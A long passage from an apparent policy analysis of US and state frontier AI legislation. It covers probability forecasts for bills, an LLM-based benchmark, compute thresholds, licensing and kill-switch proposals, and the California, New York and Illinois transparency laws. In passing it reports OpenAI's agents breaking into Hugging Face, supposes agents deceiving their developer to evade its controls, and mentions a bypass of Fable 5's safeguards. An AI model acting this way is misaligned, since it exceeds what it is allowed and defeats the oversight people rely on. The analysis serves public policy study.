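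Comparing individual stages with past rates also helps. The House passed about 6 percent of House bills in 2023 and 2024, but the chain implies a 39 percent chance for this one. The analyst should be able to defend so large a gap. She could point out that Democratic leaders will control the floor, 107 House Democrats asked for votes on AI safeguards in September, and much of the drafting is done. If the bill passes the House, the chain implies a 14 percent chance that it becomes law, compared with 27 percent for past bills that got that far. Many of those were minor, so a lower figure makes sense for a bill that regulates large companies.

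To use the PRINCE score, she needs to know how much more common such a score is among bills that pass than among bills that fail. Suppose she scored a sample of old bills and found that supporters had more than half the total in 60 percent of those that became law and 20 percent of those that failed. A score above one half would then be three times as common among the bills that passed. The odds for an AI bill start at 14 to 544. This bill's share is 56 percent, so she would multiply those odds by three, which gives 42 to 544, or a probability of about 7 percent. The score improves the bill's chances, but it will still probably fail.

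She might therefore report 15 percent for the question as worded and about 5 percent for the stand-alone bill. Nearly two thirds of the 15 percent comes from the defence bill placeholder, the input with the least evidence. The total would be 8 percent if the placeholder were 3 percent, and 24 percent if it were 20 percent. Counting how often amendments like this one survive would improve the forecast more than spending another week on the details of the bill.

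### Finding the assumption that matters

The stand-alone bill's chances depend almost entirely on Trump. He appears only in the last step of the chain, but he also influences Republican senators. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that he is open to the bill. If he is, it has a 70 percent chance in the Senate and an 80 percent chance of being signed if it reaches him. If he isn't, those chances are 20 percent and 5 percent. Under these assumptions, which reproduce the numbers in the table, the bill has an 18 percent chance overall if Trump is open to it and a 0.3 percent chance if he isn't. The 5.5 percent in the table is a weighted average of the two.

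Raising the chance that he is open from 30 to 50 percent raises the estimate to 9 percent, and cutting that chance to 10 percent lowers the estimate to 2 percent. No plausible change to the committee steps would change the estimate as much. In PRINCE, by contrast, moving the White House all the way from −3 to +3 raises the estimate only from 56 to 74 percent.

The same split explains why the table gives a 50 percent chance that Trump signs the bill. Without knowing what the Senate had done, the analyst would put that chance at about 28 percent. But the Senate is much more likely to pass the bill if Trump is open to it, so its passage is evidence that he is. Using 28 percent in the last row would cut the result almost in half.

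### GPS-Bench

Le and colleagues published GPS-Bench in September 2026 to test whether language models can do this kind of analysis. The benchmark contains 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents. The models predict whether a measure will pass, which of 34 kinds of actor it will affect, and whether it will help or harm each of them.

The benchmark scores predictions of passage by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on adopted measures and its accuracy on failed ones, so guessing scores 0.5. A model that saw the bill scored 0.80, and 0.89 if it also saw the events that led up to the bill. Knowing only the jurisdiction was enough to score 0.86. When models had to judge 329 US bills by their titles, they scored between 0.51 and 0.55. Much of the apparent skill therefore comes from knowing that some governments adopt most of what they propose and that Congress doesn't.

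An appendix describes an older system that comes closer to the analyst's task. Language models play politicians, voters, companies, security agencies and research labs, each with the utility function

*U* = *α* · Re-elect + *β* · Party + *γ* · Econ + *δ* · NatSec + *ε* · Safety

The Greek letters are the weights an actor puts on re-election, party success, the economy, national security and AI safety, which usually gets a small weight. Each actor reports a stance from −2 to +2 and how much it cares about AI at that moment. Another model, playing the government, weights the answers by electoral power and returns a probability of adoption. This resembles PRINCE, except that the probability comes from a language model's judgment instead of a fixed formula.

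Le and colleagues tested the system on 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, with names and outcomes removed. It got 37 right (77 percent). Its accuracy was 95 percent when the incentives were clear and 66 percent in hard cases, which is consistent with 18 out of 19 and 19 out of 29. It gave a 35 percent chance of passing to a frontier safety and liability bill in a state with a large AI industry, and a 27 percent chance to a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Both failed. Its misses included an anti-discrimination law that passed in a state without much of an AI industry, to which it had also given a 35 percent chance.

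The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.11. That is better than the 0.25 that a forecaster who always said 50 percent would score on yes-or-no questions, but Le and colleagues coded partly adopted and pending measures as 0.5 and counted any forecast from 0.25 to 0.75 as correct for them. Six of the 28 decisions listed in the appendix are of this kind, and someone who always said 50 percent would have got all six right with no error.

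Another simulation compared a licence for training frontier models with a duty to report large training runs.

| Situation | Licence | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a niche issue | 8% | 18% |
| After an attack on a power grid | 82% | 82% |
| High unemployment blamed on AI | 72% | 72% |
| Shrinking economy, AI seen as a source of growth | 8% | 72% |
| Before an election | 18% | 62% |

Le and colleagues rightly treat the order of these numbers as more meaningful than their size. All ten entries take one of just five values, which looks more like a language model's tendency to repeat certain numbers than a measurement. The jump to 82 percent is also hard to believe for the United States. The Hugging Face breach led to no federal law in the first five months, and expanded background checks for gun buyers failed in the Senate after the Sandy Hook shooting.

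The order is still useful, because it suggests that a licence depends more on a shock than reporting does. With a 10 percent chance of such an attack before the deadline, the licence's overall chance would be 0.1 × 82 + 0.9 × 8, or about 15 percent, and more than half of that would come from the scenario in which the attack happens. For reporting, the overall chance would be 24 percent, with about a third from that scenario.

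A more serious weakness of the 48-decision test is that the models may have reproduced outcomes from their training data instead of predicting them. When the researchers asked three models for six facts about outcomes from 2023 or later, one model got all six right, and even one with a nominal training cutoff in 2021 got four. To try to rule out memory, the researchers invented eight decisions in fictional countries, and the system got all eight right. They also reversed the main incentive in five real cases, and each forecast flipped. But the researchers had used the same theory of incentives to decide the right answers to the fictional cases. These checks therefore show that the system can apply the theory, but they don't test whether politicians behave according to it.

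People also chose many of the inputs by hand. The appendix bases public salience on polls of how many people worry about deepfakes, scams or job losses, but people who worry about an issue don't necessarily vote on it. It also gives the chance of a frontier licence as 8 percent in one place and 4 percent in another.

The obvious remedy is to test models on decisions made after their training ended, but the researchers found only three failures that recent, one vetoed state bill and two withdrawn international measures. Failures are scarce because a bill counts as adopted the day it becomes law but as failed only when the legislature adjourns, which can take two years. The researchers now say the main benchmark supersedes the 48-decision test. They have also recorded 68 predictions about pending measures, which they will score once the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Those results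 will be much better evidence than anything in the appendix.

### Probability times effect

An advocate choosing which proposal to work on needs to consider how much good each would do as well as its chance of adoption. The usual method is to multiply the two. Le and colleagues do this with hand-coded effectiveness scores of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2.

| Measure | Chance of adoption | Effectiveness | Product |
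|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI voices in robocalls | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Disclosure of election deepfakes | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Anti-discrimination audits | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Voluntary company commitments | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Licence for frontier models | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Broad liability for AI harms | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The robocall ban scores about ten times higher than the licence. But the effectiveness score measures how well a rule would achieve its aim, not how important that aim is. The ranking reverses for anyone who thinks the accidents a licence might prevent are more than about ten times as bad as the scam calls. The calculation also has to include the chances that an agency carries out the rule and that the rule lasts.

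Someone deciding where to spend money needs to know how much the money would increase the expected good from each proposal. Suppose the transparency law would do 1 unit of good and has a 15 percent chance of passing, while a licensing law would do 10 units and has a 2 percent chance. The licensing law has the higher expected value, at 0.20 units compared with 0.15. But if a $5 million campaign could raise the transparency law's chance to 20 percent, or the licensing law's to only 2.2 percent, it would add 0.05 units if spent on transparency and 0.02 if spent on licensing, so the money should go to transparency. The effect of a campaign on a bill's chances is even harder to estimate than the chances themselves, and none of these methods was designed to measure it.

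## Compute thresholds and licences for frontier models

The transparency bill in the worked example would apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. American drafters have used that figure since 2023, in bills that require developers to report and in one that would make them submit a model for testing before release. Legislators adopt compute thresholds fairly readily, but they have never required prior permission for frontier models. The Trump administration has imposed something close to that requirement without a vote in Congress.

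### Where the numbers came from

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to notify the Commerce Department when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. He relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, so he did not need a vote in Congress. GPT-4, then the strongest public model, had probably taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, and no known model had passed the threshold. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and later, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

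The order is no longer in force, but its compute threshold is still in use. California's legislature used it in SB 1047 and again in SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act uses it too. The Act's text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

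The EU chose a threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and the developer of a model in that category must test it and report serious incidents. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold without a new law.

A revenue test came next. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the June draft of the Great American AI Act used the same figure, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The AI Kill Switch Act would also use $500 million, but would count only revenue from the AI system itself. It would set its compute threshold in dollars instead of operations, covering systems whose computing would cost more than $100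 million at current cloud rates (Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*).

Drafters copy definitions of harm in the same way. California's law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, treats a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause damage above $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act and a bill in the Illinois General Assembly use almost the same wording. A sponsor who reuses a number from an existing law has one less thing to negotiate.

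### Why legislators like a number, and what it misses

A compute threshold covers a handful of companies, so most members of Congress can vote for it without burdening an employer in their district. Startups can see that they are exempt. A developer can calculate in advance whether a model will cross the threshold by multiplying the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six.

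A test of what a model can do has none of these advantages, because somebody has to build the model and agree on the test first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A court would struggle to decide whether a particular model met that definition.

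The main objection to compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active at a time. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, yet DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of leading closed models. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every eight months, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, and a law written now with a threshold of 10^26 would not cover it.

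The largest training runs grow roughly tenfold each year, according to research that Le and colleagues cite. A fixed compute threshold therefore gradually covers more of the big companies' routine products, while missing smaller models with abilities that once required more compute than the threshold. A threshold based on training cost also shifts as prices change. If a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the hourly price halves, it buys 1.4 × 10^26, so the effective compute threshold doubles without any change in the law.

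Newsom was therefore partly right to object, when he vetoed SB 1047, that a model's size doesn't determine its risk. But a legislator who accepts this objection needs a capability test to replace the compute threshold, and agencies don't have a good one. Adding a revenue test creates another gap, because a laboratory that spends billions before it sells anything would escape the heavier duties.

Both kinds of number also attract lobbying, since a company just above the threshold saves a lot if it is raised, so it matters who has the power to change it. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the compute threshold by rule, so companies could lobby that official after enactment. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, as Biometric Update's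 *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. A joint resolution needs the approval of both chambers and the president's signature, so updating the number would take almost as much agreement as passing the bill.

### A line for reporting and a line for stopping

The US federal government has adopted compute thresholds for reporting by executive order, and California and the European Union have done so by statute. No legislature has used a threshold to cap training. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no government imposed the pause.

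A developer loses more under a compute cap than under a reporting threshold. If it plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, a reporting law requires it to file some documents, but a cap of 10^26 stops it from building the model. It might spend nothing to fight the reporting law and hundreds of millions to fight the cap. A cap also does more harm if Congress sets it too low. A reporting threshold ten times too low would give an agency too many reports, while a cap ten times too low would shut down work that nobody meant to stop. A cap is also harder to enforce, because an agency would have to monitor data centres during training, whereas it can check a report afterwards.

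The president can also be an obstacle to a cap, even when leaders of the companies it would limit endorse some restraint. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and WLRN reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed. Trump responded two days later by calling the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

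### Licensing proposals since 2023

The political prospects for licensing were best on May 16, 2023, when Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Asked what rules he would write, he proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. IBM's witness argued for regulating uses of AI instead. In September, Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published a one-page framework under which an independent body would have licensed developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition.

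The senators did not turn the framework into a licensing bill in that Congress. Startups and open-weight developers objected that licences would protect the companies that already had them. Altman changed his mind, and in May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Anyone who released a model without complying would face fines of $1 million a day. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes this as testing and approval,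 while Biometric Update describes mandatory participation. A forecaster would have to settle which it is, because the bill is closer to compulsory testing than to licensing if developers may release a model after cooperating with the tests, whatever the results.

Dean Ball, who had also opposed SB 1047, called this bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Reason magazine said the bill was unlikely to pass as written. It has not passed and expires on January 3.

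### Permission without a statute

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that set up voluntary government testing. According to *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026), some people involved had pushed to make the testing mandatory. David Sacks, an influential adviser who by then worked outside the White House, kept it voluntary and got the testing window cut to 30 days. Ryan Baasch, of the National Economic Council, pushed for a clause stating that nothing in its section of the order "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

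That clause limits only what officials can do under the order. Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the department told Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed off for nineteen days, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

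Under a new legal theory, the Commerce Department treated access to a model as an export, and possibly treated the model itself as a controlled item for the first time (Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*). OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners it had named to the government. Altman said he didn't mind extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers" (CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). By mid-July, Constantin was describing this as a shift of power from the companies to the government (*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, 2026).

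Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing regime, partly because the order came after customers had started using the model. The administration later produced a framework for releases, but it was still unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

An analyst who called licensing infeasible in May 2026 would have been right that a statute could not pass, but within weeks it was clear that a developer could need permission to offer its model without one. The White House route needed the agreement of only one veto player, the president, so a later president could reverse it just as easily. A court could also reject the department's reading of export law.

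### Powers to stop a model

Most of the 2026 proposals would let a developer release a model without permission but give the government power to halt it. They differ in who decides and on what evidence.

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
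| Senate draft | Government, subject to court challenge | Certain models judged unsafe |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

Under the FRONTIER Act, provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days and final orders would generally last up to 90, with renewals, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. The Kill Switch Act is gentler, since officials could first order a company to restrict access or disable one capability. The Senate draft comes from Republican leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026) reported its outline in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, citing two Senate aides.

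Anthropic's draft seems to respond to the events of June. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a judge in Washington, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The practical difference between a licence and a stopping power is that, if officials do nothing, a licence keeps the model unreleased while a stopping power leaves it on the market. For a hypothetical developer whose new model brings in $500 million a month, a licence that always takes two months costs up to $1 billion per model. If the government instead halts one model in fifty for 45 days, each halt costs $750 million, but the average cost is only $15 million per model.

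### Taking the obstacles in order

Trump is still the main obstacle to a statute of either kind. He might accept a stopping power more readily than a licence, because his administration has already used a stopping power. But he might prefer the present arrangement, in which no statute defines the evidence he needs to use it. In the new Senate, supporters need four Republican votes to end debate, and Thune and Cruz would provide two of them if they stand by their own draft. However, they have not published the draft, and Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

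The draft would also override state AI laws. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called such preemption a "non-starter" when Obernolte and Trahan released the draft in June (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A stopping power could therefore fail because of the preemption clause that sponsors add to win industry's support.

The best evidence on coalitions is a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, sent to Senate leaders on September 16. Their minimum demands were binding standards set by government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They also wanted more examination of models before deployment, but they did not ask for a licence. Licensing therefore lacks the support of an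 organised group that broad. Support for a government power to halt catastrophically risky models is more varied, since Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have it.

The cost comparison explains much of the companies' behaviour. Anthropic can offer a narrow stopping power because it expects to face an order rarely, and it saw in June how an unwritten power can be used. OpenAI's June blueprint rejected letting CAISI approve or block models. OpenAI later supported standards on when development must slow or stop, but that doesn't commit it to a licence.

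Public attention makes the power to order a stop slightly more feasible politically, because a candidate can explain a kill switch in one sentence and about a quarter of voters in November called AI a crucial factor. Companies would still have a good chance of winning the less publicised argument over whether a judge or a cabinet secretary signs the order.

Licensing looks worst on agency capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI's blueprint would have had CAISI develop the methods later, with the companies it was measuring. The institute compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents to the government. Four years later, officials still hadn't settled which incidents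 companies must report.

A reporting scheme can work with vague terms, because the agency merely gets too many reports or too few. A licensing office needs a definite standard for approval, because it has to reject particular models and defend those decisions in court. The office would lack a reliable way to decide which models pass, though the workload would be manageable. If eight developers each released five models a year and each review took 30 days, it would have three or four reviews open at a time.

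### Whether 2026 changed the answer

People who call licensing infeasible can point to three years of proposals without a statute. Altman, who had asked for licences, later opposed them, and Trump dismissed the danger two months after the Hugging Face breach. Those who disagree reply that most of this evidence comes from an earlier period. By autumn the Senate's Republican leader was negotiating over a power to block models, a leading developer was circulating a bill that included one, and the administration had already shut down two models.

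The dates weaken part of that reply. Commerce issued its order to Anthropic a month before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach can't have caused it. The breach does seem to have helped advance stopping powers. Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and Anadolu Agency links the two. But none of the movement since July has been towards a statute that bars developers from proceeding until a regulator approves. The claim that such measures are infeasible has become much weaker for stopping powers but has barely changed for licences.

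### How aircraft and drugs came to need approval

Congress did require prior approval in two other industries. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Commerce Department license pilots and certify aircraft. Much of the aviation industry had asked for it because crashes were frightening away passengers and investors. Engineers also already knew how to inspect a wing or an engine.

Drug approval took longer and came in two steps. A bill introduced in 1933 was still stuck in Congress in 1937, when a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, many of them children. Congress passed the bill the next year. The law required companies to submit safety evidence before selling a new drug, but they could go ahead after 60 days unless the government objected. Congress did not require explicit government approval until 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects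 in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe.

Some of those conditions hold for AI. Bills are waiting, and OpenAI argues that people won't adopt a technology they don't trust, much as aircraft makers did. Two conditions are missing. No children died in the Hugging Face breach, and evaluators have no method as dependable as an engine inspection or a toxicity test. The drug history suggests that the power to stop a release is a plausible first step towards licensing, though for drugs the second step took 24 years and another disaster.

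### What to expect by January 2029

The estimates below are judgments about federal statutes enacted by January 3, 2029, in any bill.

| Proposal | Chance | Would raise it | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty above a compute threshold | 15% | Republican votes for Trahan's bill in committee | A veto threat from Trump |
| Power to stop a model | 8% | A published Senate text with Thune and Cruz as sponsors | No Senate text by the end of 2027 |
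| Licence before release | 2% | Deaths that investigators trace to a released model | Continued lack of agreed tests |
| Cap on training | Under 1% | An agreement with China to limit training | A large developer's public campaign against limits |

The reporting figure comes from the worked example. The stopping-power figure assumes that about half of the federal laws that could pass with a reporting duty would also include a stopping power. The licence figure assumes a 5 percent chance of a fatal disaster clearly caused by a released model. It also assumes that Congress would have a 20 percent chance of enacting a licence after such a disaster and a 1 percent chance otherwise. The total is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1, or about 2 percent, and roughly half of it depends on the disaster.

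The government is far more likely to hold back another model without a new statute. It did so twice in June 2026, once by order and once by request, so the chance of another case before Trump leaves office is probably well above one half. A ruling that export law doesn't cover access to a model would lower that estimate. If the administration published its framework with clear criteria and deadlines, formal orders might become rarer, but companies would routinely ask for permission.

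## Transparency laws as the achievable option

While bills for licences and stopping powers were pending in Congress, three states enacted laws that require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California enacted the first on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026.

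### The experts Newsom asked

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three people to advise him on what California should do instead: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish how they manage risk and outsiders would be able to check what they published. The report also favoured whistleblower protection, incident reporting, and thresholds that officials can revise, but it took no position on any bill.

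The experts reasoned that the evidence on the worst risks was still thin, so the state should adopt rules that produce more of it. This helped politically because people who disagreed about the danger could support the same rule, whether they expected the incident reports to show little of concern or to justify stronger rules.

### What California passed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a modest bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added the safety-plan duties in the summer, after the experts had reported. The heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Such a company must:

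- publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

Any developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The maximum penalty per violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties.

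The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the substantial concessions Wiener made to meet opponents' concerns. He dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. He also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who finds a problem isn't covered.

Wiener also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, a change that looks more important after the events of 2026. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under this law. It would have had one if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, provided the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk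 and the test wasn't designed to elicit such behaviour.

These concessions didn't win votes in the legislature. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), almost the same as the 30 to 9 for SB 1047. But some companies and the governor changed their positions. Anthropic, which had been guarded about SB 1047 even after Wiener amended it, was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called the new law "a positive step" in a statement quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The California Chamber of Commerce moved from outright opposition to opposing the bill unless Wiener amended it further. Oakland Privacy, which had wanted changes to SB 1047, supported SB 53 as it stood.

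Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, objected that the law regulates how companies develop AI, and hinted that Congress might override it (Lima-Strong, in *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*).

### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 reached its final form. The New York bill was much tougher than SB 53. According to the California committee's comparison, it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and required developers to report incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

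Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the RAISE Act. New York governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as chapter amendments (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul's proposed amendments were a complete rewrite and that the two sides were deadlocked for a time. Legislative leaders won some provisions back, and she signed on December 19. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the weakening to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul gave a different reason in her signing memorandum, writing that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements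 for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

The amended law, which she signed in March 2026, largely follows California's. It replaced a test based on training cost with the $500 million revenue test, and it has no ban on risky releases. It cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature kept the 72-hour deadline. The law also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) lists among the changes agreed at signing. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

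In terms of veto player theory, chapter amendments let a governor make an offer instead of only accepting or rejecting the legislature's. A New York law should therefore end up closer to the governor's preferences than a federal law would to the president's. A forecast that Hochul would sign the RAISE Act in 2025 would have been correct, but most of the provisions that made it stronger than California's law were gone three months later.

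### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, uses the same $500 million test. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except mainly that Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

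Illinois's frontier AI safety bill met little resistance. The House passed it unanimously on May 27, and Governor JB Pritzker announced the same day that he would sign it (Varona (2026), in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). The Senate vote was 52 to 5, according to AnIntent, which cites NBC News. In its clearest concession, the final text delays the duties to have a framework and an audit until a year after the law takes effect in January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*).

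| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Revenue test for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
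| Main provisions removed | Audits from 2030; $10 million penalty | Ban on risky releases; $10 million and $30 million penalties | Unclear |

### Why these bills passed

The usual explanation for why transparency laws are achievable is that they require companies to do what they already do. Anthropic made this point in its letter supporting SB 53 and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices. The explanation fits California and New York well but Illinois less well, because Illinois requires a yearly compliance audit by an outsider, which was not standard practice. But the audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out, so the company still chooses the standard it has to meet.

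None of the three laws requires developers to get a regulator's permission, and New York's ban on risky releases was dropped. But SB 1047 didn't require permission either, and Newsom vetoed it. To become law at present, a frontier AI bill probably has to avoid requiring prior approval, but doing so is clearly not enough.

The evidence on liability is better, because the penalties changed during the negotiations. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and 30 percent for repeat offences. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same as those New York's legislature chose. Both states ended up with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation, a tenth of the earlier figure. Both also made other concessions at the same time, so nobody can say how much each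 one mattered. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies still called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error.

Light demands on agencies seem to have mattered less. California gave the work to an existing emergency office, and Illinois will leave the checking to auditors whom developers pay. But New York created a new office, which Hochul had agreed to.

Newsom's experts can directly explain only the California case, and even there they helped Newsom politically more than they shaped the law's text. They had warned against thresholds based on a company's size, since a small company can build a risky model. The Chamber and its allies cited that warning to Wiener, but he kept the $500 million test. He also dropped the audits, although the committee noted that they matched the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation. The group's three leaders still endorsed the law in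 a statement included in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). They said it "moves us towards" their principles, which is accurate but cautious. Their endorsement let Newsom sign a frontier safety bill without appearing to reverse his veto.

Another reason that fits all three states is that such a law had become a way for a Democratic governor to oppose Trump at little cost to local employers. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he cited the federal AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks. By the time he signed SB 53, Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI, and Newsom's office described the new law as filling a gap left by the federal government. Hochul signed New York's law eight days after Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force against state AI laws,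 and wrote that Washington "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". Pritzker likewise complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to act (WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026)).

### Why an audit could pass in Illinois

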